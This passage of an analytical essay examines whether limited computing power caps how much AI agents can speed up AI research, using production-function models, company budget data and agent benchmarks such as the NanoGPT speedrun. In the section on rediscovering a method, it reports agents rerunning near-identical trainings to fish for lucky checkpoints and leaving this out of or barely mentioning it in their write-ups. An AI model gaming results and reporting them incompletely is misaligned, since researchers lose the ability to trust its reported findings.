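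Their other answers support this. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project only 5 percent faster, and researcher 5 said 15 to 20 percent. Researcher 3 expected a tenfold speedup, and researcher 4 expected a massive one. Researchers 3 and 4 also gave the highest estimates of the speedup for a whole project.

Five people are too few to be conclusive. Forethought found them through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They answered before AI agents were doing much research, so they had to imagine such help. Still, even the most optimistic expected 900 times the labor to make AI progress only about 20 times faster.

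## Why limited computing power limits the gain

Even with shorter experiments, researchers would have too few chips to run them on. Suppose a company's researchers prepare 100 experiments a week, which fill all the chips it sets aside for research. AI then lets them prepare 1,000. The chips can still run only 100 of that size, so 900 go untested. The researchers gain something, because they can pick the 100 most promising ideas, design each test more carefully or make some tests smaller. But for research to go ten times faster, they would have to learn ten times as much from the same amount of computing.

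### The argument step by step

The argument that compute will hold research back has four steps:

1. Finding better algorithms and training methods takes both labor and experiment compute.
2. AI multiplies the labor but not the chips.
3. Additional labor is a poor replacement for missing experiment compute.
4. Research therefore speeds up much less than labor does.

Few people reject the first step of the argument, but some improvements need little compute. One example, from Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is better software around an existing model. (A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without additional chips.) Davidson argues that if large experiments became the bottleneck, companies would shift their effort to work that relied on them least.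 This would help only until such improvements ran out.

Most of the growth in AI computing capacity would happen even if AI gave researchers no help, so it is part of the normal pace of research and doesn't count toward a speedup. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that this capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year worldwide, while the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

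AI can add to the supply of chips by earning companies the money to buy more, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly than AI's direct help with research. Local opposition can also block data centers, as it did with at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. It is therefore reasonable to assume that AI doesn't change the number of chips over a year or so.

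Most of the disagreement is about the third step.

### How well labor replaces compute

Davidson models this with the kind of formula given earlier for code and human effort, which economists call a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. He gives labor and compute equal weight:

research speedup = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's levels of labor and compute are both set to 1. A tenfold serial speedup of labor with the same chips raises labor to 10 and leaves compute at 1.

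The parameter ρ (rho) expresses how well one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At 1, either can fully replace the other, and the research speedup is the average of the two, or 5.5. At 0, the formula becomes the square root of labor times compute, so additional labor always helps, but each tenfold increase speeds up research only 3.2-fold. Below 0, scarce compute caps the speed of research however much labor there is. The elasticity of substitution σ is 1/(1 − ρ).

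For example, if ρ is −0.2, ten times the labor contributes 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives a research speedup of 2.8. With unlimited labor, the labor term shrinks to zero, so the speedup is 0.5^−5, or 32.

| ρ | σ | Research speedup from ten times the labor | Labor needed for ten times the research | Research speedup from unlimited labor |
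|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 100 times | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | about 200 times | about 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | about 800 times | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | impossible | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | impossible | 2 |

With ten times the labor, the research speedup falls only from 3.2 to 2.4 as ρ goes from 0 to −0.4. But ρ has a much larger effect on how much labor a tenfold research speedup would take. If ρ is 0, 100 times the labor is enough, while no amount is enough if ρ is below about −0.3.

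This also makes ρ hard to estimate from experience so far. If AI has doubled the productivity of a company's labor, research should be 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. Nobody can measure the speed of research accurately enough to tell these apart.

The ceiling also depends on the equal weights. Davidson chose them because AI companies pay a lot for both talented researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is in surplus. If compute has a weight of 0.3 instead, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.4 rises from 5.7 to 20, and a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 2.4.

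### Greenblatt's rule

Greenblatt's formula, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, corresponds to a ρ of 0 with slightly more weight on labor. With compute fixed, ten times the labor speeds up research by a factor of 3.5, and a tenfold speedup takes about 66 times the labor.

However, the figure of 66 is outside the rule's intended range. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt proposed the rule only for increases of less than 30-fold and warned that the relationship might be quite different beyond that. At 30-fold, the rule gives a research speedup of 6.5. The labor required also depends heavily on the exponent. A tenfold research speedup takes 27 times the labor with an exponent of 0.7 and more than 2,000 times with 0.3, the two ends of Greenblatt's range.

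All of these numbers assume faster staff rather than more staff. If λ is 0.7, having ten times as many people is equivalent to making the existing staff 5 times faster, which would speed up research only 2.4-fold.

The rule implies that the speedups AI gives today have modest effects. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* puts the serial speedup of engineering at 1.6 and the AI progress speedup at 1.15 to 1.2. If all labor were 1.6 times as fast, the rule would give a research speedup of 1.3 and an AI progress speedup of 1.2. The paper's range extends a little lower because engineering is only part of the labor.

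Anthropic seems to expect limited compute to hold back progress much more than Greenblatt does. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff had reported, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt thinks a serial labor speedup of 5.3 would be enough. He assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of progress, which means that doubling the pace takes a research speedup of 2.5. On that assumption, Anthropic's estimate implies a labor exponent of only about 0.25. But Greenblatt suspects that the fourfold figure reflects people's general impressions, in which case neither it nor the 40-fold figure measures a serial labor speedup.

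### An estimate borrowed from factories

In an essay that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI took its value for ρ from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital (such as buildings and machines) is 0.7 in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI concluded that AI-driven acceleration would fade before algorithms had become ten times as efficient, but acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

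Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. These values imply ceilings on the speedup of about 2 to 100 times, so the ceiling depends largely on which industry's estimate is used.

He also gives reasons to doubt that any of these numbers apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply labor by a thousand with the same number of chips. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks AIs doing research could reorganize their work in days or weeks because they would think very fast.

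Another problem is that factory data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If they are right, better workers can speed up progress a great deal with the same chips.

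Finally, Davidson doubts the low ceilings. He has talked with AI researchers about what unlimited labor could do, such as stopping failing experiments early, designing better ones and improving every part of the software. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he favors a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

The narrow range of the factory data is a good reason to put little weight on −0.4, but it doesn't show whether the true value is higher or lower. The argument from ceilings favors a higher value, but anyone who already thinks compute is a hard limit will find a low ceiling believable. Davidson concedes that a skeptic could take that position.

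Even his range leaves a tenfold research speedup a long way off. It would take between 100 and 800 times the labor.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

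Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing became much cheaper over this period while wages didn't. If compute can easily replace labor, a company should respond by buying a great deal more compute per employee. If it can't, the company should buy only a little more and spend a growing share of its budget on people. In symbols:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

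Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means labor and compute are good substitutes. When compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor, companies use about 380 times as much of it per employee. With equal weights on labor and compute, ten times the labor would speed up research 4.6-fold, and a tenfold speedup would take only 25 times the labor.

In a different model, research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive because the largest runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies bought more compute anyway, which, under this model, suggests that they couldn't do without it. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, additional labor achieves nothing without additional large experiments.

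The two models therefore imply that ten times the labor would speed up research either 4.6-fold or not at all. Whitfill and Wu also calculated margins of error that allow for mistakes in the data. These imply an elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power of about 1.3 to 3.9 in the first model. The upper limit in the second is about 0.7, the same as the figure for factories.

The least reliable data are on research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. By contrast, Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year put final training runs at less than a tenth of OpenAI's compute for research and development. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates would not be affected. But if the true ratio changed over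 time, both estimates could be off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of such experiments constant.

The staff numbers also combine researchers with people in sales or operations, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method treats all labor as the same, so it can't show what faster or smarter researchers would achieve.

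### Counting compute or counting large experiments

The two models give very different estimates. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill and Wu leaned toward the model with large experiments. They reasoned that if research depended only on raw compute, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate so much.

Past growth in compute and labor is also evidence against combining raw compute with a low ρ. According to the AI Futures Project, the compute available for machine-learning research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet appeared, and 2025. Greenblatt, who wrote most of that essay, has guessed that labor grew perhaps a hundredfold over the same period, after allowing for the inefficiency of large teams.

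If compute and labor had been equally important in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, a sensible company would now spend only about 1 percent of its research budget on compute, because it would have so many chips per researcher that additional chips would be nearly useless. In fact, AI companies spend heavily on chips, and their researchers ask for more.

Davidson found this objection to the simple formula compelling. He thought it was weaker if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, because companies have scaled up their training runs at least as fast as their compute for experiments. They would then need ever more chips just to run the same number of large experiments.

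In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs and $4.5 billion on other research and development compute. The $4.5 billion would pay for at most nine experiments as large as all the final runs together, 900 that are a hundredth of that size, or 9,000 that are a thousandth. Researchers can test many ideas if they can learn what they need from the smallest of these experiments. But if a test has to be within a factor of 100 of the final run, as one person in an online discussion guessed, a tenfold increase in ideas would quickly use up the available compute.

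Large experiments may be necessary because some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, may fail on very small models, and others help small models but hurt large ones.

Davidson has two objections. The first is that researchers might learn to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones. The second is that the number of large experiments the world's chips could support fell over the past decade, so algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were a hard bottleneck. This is hard to check because estimates of algorithmic progress are so imprecise that a considerable slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

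A company could also get around a shortage of computing power by training smaller models. Greenblatt suggested that a company with automated researchers could concentrate on training runs of about 10^25 FLOP, even if it had enough computing power for runs a thousand times larger. He estimated that it would give up gains equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research went 20 times faster at the smaller size, the company would make up that loss in less than three months. But some abilities may appear only in larger models, in which case the company could not make up the loss this way.

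### What companies' budgets suggest

Budgets also give a rough indication of how much labor and compute each contribute. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which research speeds up when a company has 1 percent more of that input. If the company divides its money in the best way, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to measure research effort.

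The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labor is 41 percent of that total, but only 13 percent if compute spending was $4.5 billion, as Epoch AI estimates. If these shares are used as exponents in a formula like Greenblatt's, ten times the labor speeds up research by factors of 2.6 and 1.4, respectively.

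Both estimates may be too low. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which salary figures may leave out. They also can't hire people who think ten times faster at any price, so their spending on ordinary staff is a poor guide to what such speed would be worth. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, even though the company spends more on chips.

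More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In a September 2026 review of the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and offered no better estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how an AI company might pace its research, assumes an illustrative elasticity of ½ for compute, meaning that four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

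Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize. The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest cutting the cost by using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

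The table shows why doubling may not be enough. To learn whether a tenfold research speedup is possible, a company would have to give some teams far more labor than usual without giving them more chips. AI agents make this experiment more practical, because nobody could have hired 100 times as many people.

### A slow, a normal and an automated company

The best-known reply to the compute argument is a thought experiment that doesn't use an estimate of ρ. In the AI Futures Project essay he wrote with help from Eli Lifland, Greenblatt asks readers to compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labor to use it.

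| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | all like the median at a leading AI company | like today's staff after rapid hiring | all like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
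| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The automated company represents the normal company after AI has taken over its research. It has 10 million chips for one year, but its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so the year gives them as much time to think as 50 years would give a person. Relative to their thinking speed, the chips are 50 times slower, so the table lists only 200,000 chips instead of 10 million.

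Greenblatt first compares the slow company with the normal one. The slow company's staff have a week to plan, run and interpret experiments that use as much compute as the normal company uses in a year. He guesses that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match the slow company's progress, so it makes at least about ten times as much progress with the same compute.

Compared with the normal company, the automated company again has 50 times as much time and better staff. It also has 50 times as many people instead of five times as many, which is meant to offset the inefficiency of larger teams. Greenblatt concludes that its research should go at least ten times faster, and his best guess is about 20 times.

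The comparison is useful because many people find it easier to imagine having too little labor than having an enormous amount. Someone who expects the slow company to achieve almost nothing, but expects automation to barely speed up the normal company, has to explain why the two cases differ.

### Why the two steps may differ

The CES formula offers such an explanation. With Greenblatt's allowances for larger teams, each step up multiplies effective labor by about 160, not counting differences in staff quality. If the formula has equal weights at the normal company, the steps compare as follows.

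| ρ | Normal company's speed compared with the slow one | Automated company's speed compared with the normal one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times | 13 times |
| −0.2 | 23 times | 6.8 times |
| −0.4 | 37 times | 4.2 times |

If ρ is 0, the two steps are nearly equal, as Greenblatt's argument requires. If ρ is −0.4, the slow company is even worse off than he supposes, but automation makes the normal company only about four times as fast. So someone can agree with everything he says about the slow company and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

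Greenblatt anticipates this objection and compares it to growing wheat. A field with a hundredth of the usual water produces far less wheat, but one with 100 times the usual water doesn't produce much more. He answers that farmers can adjust how much water they use, while AI companies can't buy much faster or much better people. He sees no reason why the gains from faster thinking would level off right at human speed.

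Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could also wonder whether speeding up to our level would help, and we know that it would. He argues that because we don't know where the limit lies, we should expect about as much from the next step as the aliens should from theirs.

The aliens would have far more chips than they had time to write experiments for, so they would hardly ask for more. Human researchers ask for more chips all the time, which is some evidence that compute already limits them more than it would limit the aliens. Davidson made this point in an online discussion of his essay, but conceded that the aliens could still use additional chips for work that needs little thought, such as an automated search through thousands of designs.

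Other readers questioned whether the slow company is a fair comparison. AI companies have developed their methods for about the number of chips per researcher that they have now. A company that suddenly had 625,000 chips per person would waste most of them, but one that had always had that many would have automated far more of its experiments and would do much better. The comparison would then overstate the normal company's advantage and the gain to expect from automation. But an automated company would also get better at using its abundant labor as it adapted.

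One reader expected a tenfold rather than a 20-fold gain because coordinating so many researchers is hard. A thousand research groups working at once might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The essay allows for large teams being less efficient, but it assumes that AI researchers are varied enough not to all think of the same ideas, which might well be false for many copies of one model.

The comparison also leaves out the time that experiments take to run. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore any difficulty in spreading a training run over more chips. In practice, the automated researchers would do 50 months' worth of thinking during a training run that takes a month.

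Greenblatt's 0.55 rule gives a similar result to his comparison. A 160-fold increase in labor raised to the power 0.55 is about 16, and better staff could account for the difference between that and 20. This isn't independent support, since both the rule and the comparison come from Greenblatt's judgment of how research works. A 160-fold increase is also far outside the range for which he proposed the rule. Even on the comparison's fairly optimistic view, a tenfold research speedup would take 200,000 researchers of the highest quality, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, which is far more than an AI that makes today's staff ten times as productive would provide.

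### AI workers need chips too

AI workers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so running more AI workers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas. The calculations so far leave out this tradeoff because they treat AI labor as if it used no compute.

In the discussion around the turn of 2025, Thane raised this as a disadvantage of AI engineers compared with human ones. Greenblatt replied with a rough estimate for 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each active a quarter of the time and otherwise waiting, for example for experiments to finish. At public prices, their combined output would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to an employee's salary. The same money would rent about 23 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour, a negligible number for a company that has hundreds of thousands of chips.

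Engineers now use agents much more heavily. The rewrite of Bun used about $165,000 worth of AI in 11 days, a rate of $5.5 million a year. At that rate, 1,000 engineers would use $5.5 billion worth a year, more than half of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on compute for research and development in 2025. Public prices are probably well above what the computing costs an AI company, and few engineers could keep 64 agents usefully busy all year, but the cost of AI labor is no longer negligible.

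OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The company didn't publish the share itself, but it must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any AI company spends running AI for research.

The AI Futures Project essay assumes that the automated company runs 200,000 AI researchers on about ten H100s each, which takes up 2 million of its 10 million chips. Having only the remaining 80 percent for experiments lowers the speed of research by about 10 percent, according to Greenblatt's formula.

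The AI researchers need this few chips only because the company has already found ways to run very capable AI with little computing power. If each researcher needed 50 chips, all 200,000 would occupy every chip the company owns, leaving none for experiments. The company would have to use fewer AI researchers or slower ones. This makes a very large labor speedup less likely early on, when AI that can do the work has only just appeared and still takes a lot of computing power to run.

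How should a company divide its chips once AI does nearly all the research labor? If s is the share of chips that run AI workers, Greenblatt's formula and the allowance for large teams make the speed of research proportional to:

s^(0.55 × λ) × (1 − s)^0.45

The best share of chips for AI workers is 27 percent if λ is 0.3 and 46 percent if it is 0.7. That leaves between about half and three quarters for experiments.

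Models of AI progress often include only one of these two uses of compute, running AI researchers and running experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes only the first, so its conclusions don't apply where compute for experiments is the bottleneck, a limitation stated in the paper.

Chips are more valuable for research when they supply labor as well as experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the chips makes research only 1.4 times as fast if the staff is human. If AI does the labor, doubling the chips also doubles the number of AI workers, and research becomes 1.8 times as fast when λ is 0.7.

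## Whether AI can get more from each experiment

A company could learn more from a fixed number of chips by wasting fewer runs, using the chips more fully, testing ideas on smaller models, predicting some results without running the experiments, or choosing better ideas.

### Five ways to save compute

Bugs and crashes waste runs. If they use up 30 percent of a company's experiment compute, eliminating them all would give the company 1.4 times as many useful results. AI can check the code before a run starts and stop a run that is going wrong. An AI system called Station, for example, found that a public training program had been ignoring one of its settings for months without anyone noticing. People would have learned nothing from any experiment that varied this setting.

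Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assume pre-training reaches 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed. Going from 25 to 50 percent would double the number of experiments, and even reaching 100 percent would only quadruple it. AI can help by writing faster low-level code. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, an AI system sped up one such piece of code, used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, by over 15 percent compared with the best human versions.

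Researchers can make experiments smaller with the help of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as training compute grows. A common form is:

error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

A researcher trains a few small models, finds the values of a and b that fit them, and uses those values to predict the error at full size. Runs with a thousandth, a three-hundredth and a hundredth of the full compute together use about 1.4 percent as much compute as one full run. Researchers already do this, so AI saves compute only if it makes even smaller runs informative, which gets harder as the runs shrink. If b is off by 0.01, the prediction for the part of the error above the floor is off by about 5 percent at 100 times the compute and 7 percent at 1,000 times, and many useful ideas improve a model by less than that.

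A prediction reliable enough to act on makes the experiment unnecessary, which saves all the compute it would have used. Better research taste saves compute by raising the share of ideas that work. If one idea in 20 succeeds today and better choices make it one in ten, each success takes half as much compute. These two savings overlap because much of research taste is predicting which ideas will work.

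Eliminating the wasted runs and doubling the use of the chips would together give about 2.9 times as many results. A tenfold gain would require another factor of 3.5 from smaller runs and better choices.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of how people and AI improve a training method. It is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

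People did most of this. Four of the first 77 records are credited to an AI agent, each time together with a person. Muon, a human-invented method for adjusting the model during training, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and companies later used it for much larger models. By METR's count, ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas added a further factor of 3, and ideas invented for the contest added a further factor of 1.6.

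In July 2026, METR compared what people and AI agents achieve in the contest for the same money. Two prolific contributors told METR that six of their records took a total of about 140 hours and cut the training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. After correcting these estimates, which tended to be too low, METR settled on 16 hours per percent, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

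Six agents then had up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which is equivalent to one or two human contributions.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same gain. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it, because they tend to find the easy improvements early and then stall. The figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

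Some of the gains were also of little use. The maintainer of the contest's code would accept about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings, and some of the agents' changes worked only for the contest's exact quality target. The maintainer's favorite change was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each training step took.

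METR's data also allow a rough comparison of what agents and the two contributors spent on compute for experiments. At the expenditure horizon, an agent has by definition spent $2,500 for each percent of improvement. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs, so these agents spent $1,750 to $2,250 per percent on experiments. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and together set 25 records. If their other records were worth as much as the six they described, they spent only $150 to $200 on chips per percent.

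The agents therefore used roughly ten times as much experiment compute as these two people for the same gain. The comparison relies on the two people's memories, and METR thinks its setup, which gave each agent 32 chips throughout, encouraged wasteful experiments. One of the contributors said the bottleneck had been "ideas, not compute", and the agents seem to have made up for weaker ideas by running more experiments.

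### Better models need fewer experiments

Stronger agents than those in METR's test were available by late summer. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs with 18 models on a different version of the contest, which counts the training steps a model needs to reach the target quality, regardless of how long each step takes. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human method needed 2,600.

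| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days to best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |

Fable 5 did slightly better in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three, so it needed about a third of the chip time for the same result. It also did much better than earlier agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). In May, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 together used about 14,000 chip-hours over some 10,000 runs, and the better of the two reached 2,930 steps. Fable 5's best run beat that within about 1,700 chip-hours.

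These ratios are rough. Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after a day, and the August table shows only the best of several attempts. The May total covers all sessions of both agents. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models after the same number of experiments, so their advantage didn't come only from running more experiments.

Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but they tested them differently. Training starts from random numbers, so the same method gives a slightly different result each time. If a new method is truly better by an amount equal to the typical random variation (one standard deviation), and an agent trains once with each method, the better one will look worse 24 percent of the time. With three runs of each, this happens 11 percent of the time, and with eight, 2 percent. Weaker models often rejected an idea after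 one run, or because their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline cases and saved the full eight runs for ideas that looked promising.

Agents can avoid many of those repeats by testing two methods from the same random starting numbers. In 42 of the runs, they discovered that two trainings with the same starting numbers still differ, but by much less than trainings with different ones. If sharing a start cuts the random variation to a third, training each method once is about as reliable as training each nine times from different starts.

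The stronger agents also went back to old results. Opus 5 retested a setting after other parts of the method had changed and set a new record. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

Some agents replaced training runs with small simulations. Kimi K3 used one to find out why a method had failed badly and then fixed the problem, though the method still did worse than the usual one. In another simulation, it found settings that made one calculation nearly perfect, but the real training run came out slightly worse. Simulations like these need little compute and can rule out mistakes, but they don't reliably show what will improve a model.

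None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents also started from an ordinary method, which leaves more easy improvements to find. Prime Intellect mentions a related test by the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight chips and recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress.

### Rediscovering a method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), adds written feedback, such as error messages, to the scores used in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the model can learn what went wrong and not just that it failed.

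GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours, about $6,000 at $2 an hour, to beat a strong existing method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method made training slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared results after similar wall-clock time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

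Both agents also spent compute repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Checking every result would take more labor and probably more runs, which would use up some of the savings from AI.

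Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned the method after several failed experiments. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test covered one method and compared agents with a finished paper rather than with people who had the same 3,000 chip-hours. It is therefore better evidence that agents couldn't replace the researchers than of how efficiently agents and people use compute.

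### Open-ended questions

Research is harder still when nobody has defined a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble its earlier data. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

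They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Their first hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents failed mainly because they tested these hypotheses badly. They saved compute by using small datasets that they had written or picked by hand, but then they took a negative result as decisive, discarded ideas that deserved a better test, and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

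AI reviewers found many of the same faults that the human authors did, and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review rounds. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they mostly just added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

The scores are imprecise because there were only two papers and the graders knew that AI had written them. Much of the work at AI companies may also be more like improving a known metric than answering open questions. But people still have to decide which results are worth pursuing at large scale, and poor choices are expensive.

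### Predicting results without running experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured one part of research taste directly. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. Half were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Each model carried out the changes it had proposed. Five models then predicted the new score from the old program, its score and the proposed change.

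The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82 percent of the 269 usable ideas. Its R², the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-6 Astra's was 0.38. All the models underestimated large changes. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for identifying abusive comments but 0.39 for dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by nearly as much.

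If the gains from ideas follow a bell curve, it is possible to estimate how much compute this accuracy saves. The idea that a model ranks highest achieves, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. For Opus 5.5 that is 70 percent. A researcher choosing ideas at random would have to run four or five experiments to find one as good as the model's pick from ten ideas, and about 16 to match its pick from 100.

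But researchers don't choose at random. Bansal and colleagues didn't ask human experts to make the same predictions, so it is unknown whether Opus 5.5 predicts better than they do. Suppose an expert's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the results, compared with 0.7 for Opus 5.5. Given 100 ideas, she would need to test two or three to find one as good as the model's first choice. Using the model would then reduce the number of experiments two- to threefold, rather than about 16-fold, and wouldn't reduce it at all if she predicted as well as the model does.

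The saving could be smaller in practice. Half of the ideas were supposed to do harm, so the results were more spread out than those of ideas that researchers hope will work, which makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. The experiments also took at most 15 minutes, and none trained a large language model. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace them.

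### People and AI together

In the tests above, agents mostly worked alone, whereas at AI companies people mostly direct them. A researcher could reject an agent's weak ideas, notice when it gives up too early, and leave it to find bugs and repeat borderline experiments. METR thinks a researcher and an agent together could do much better than either alone, but did not test this.

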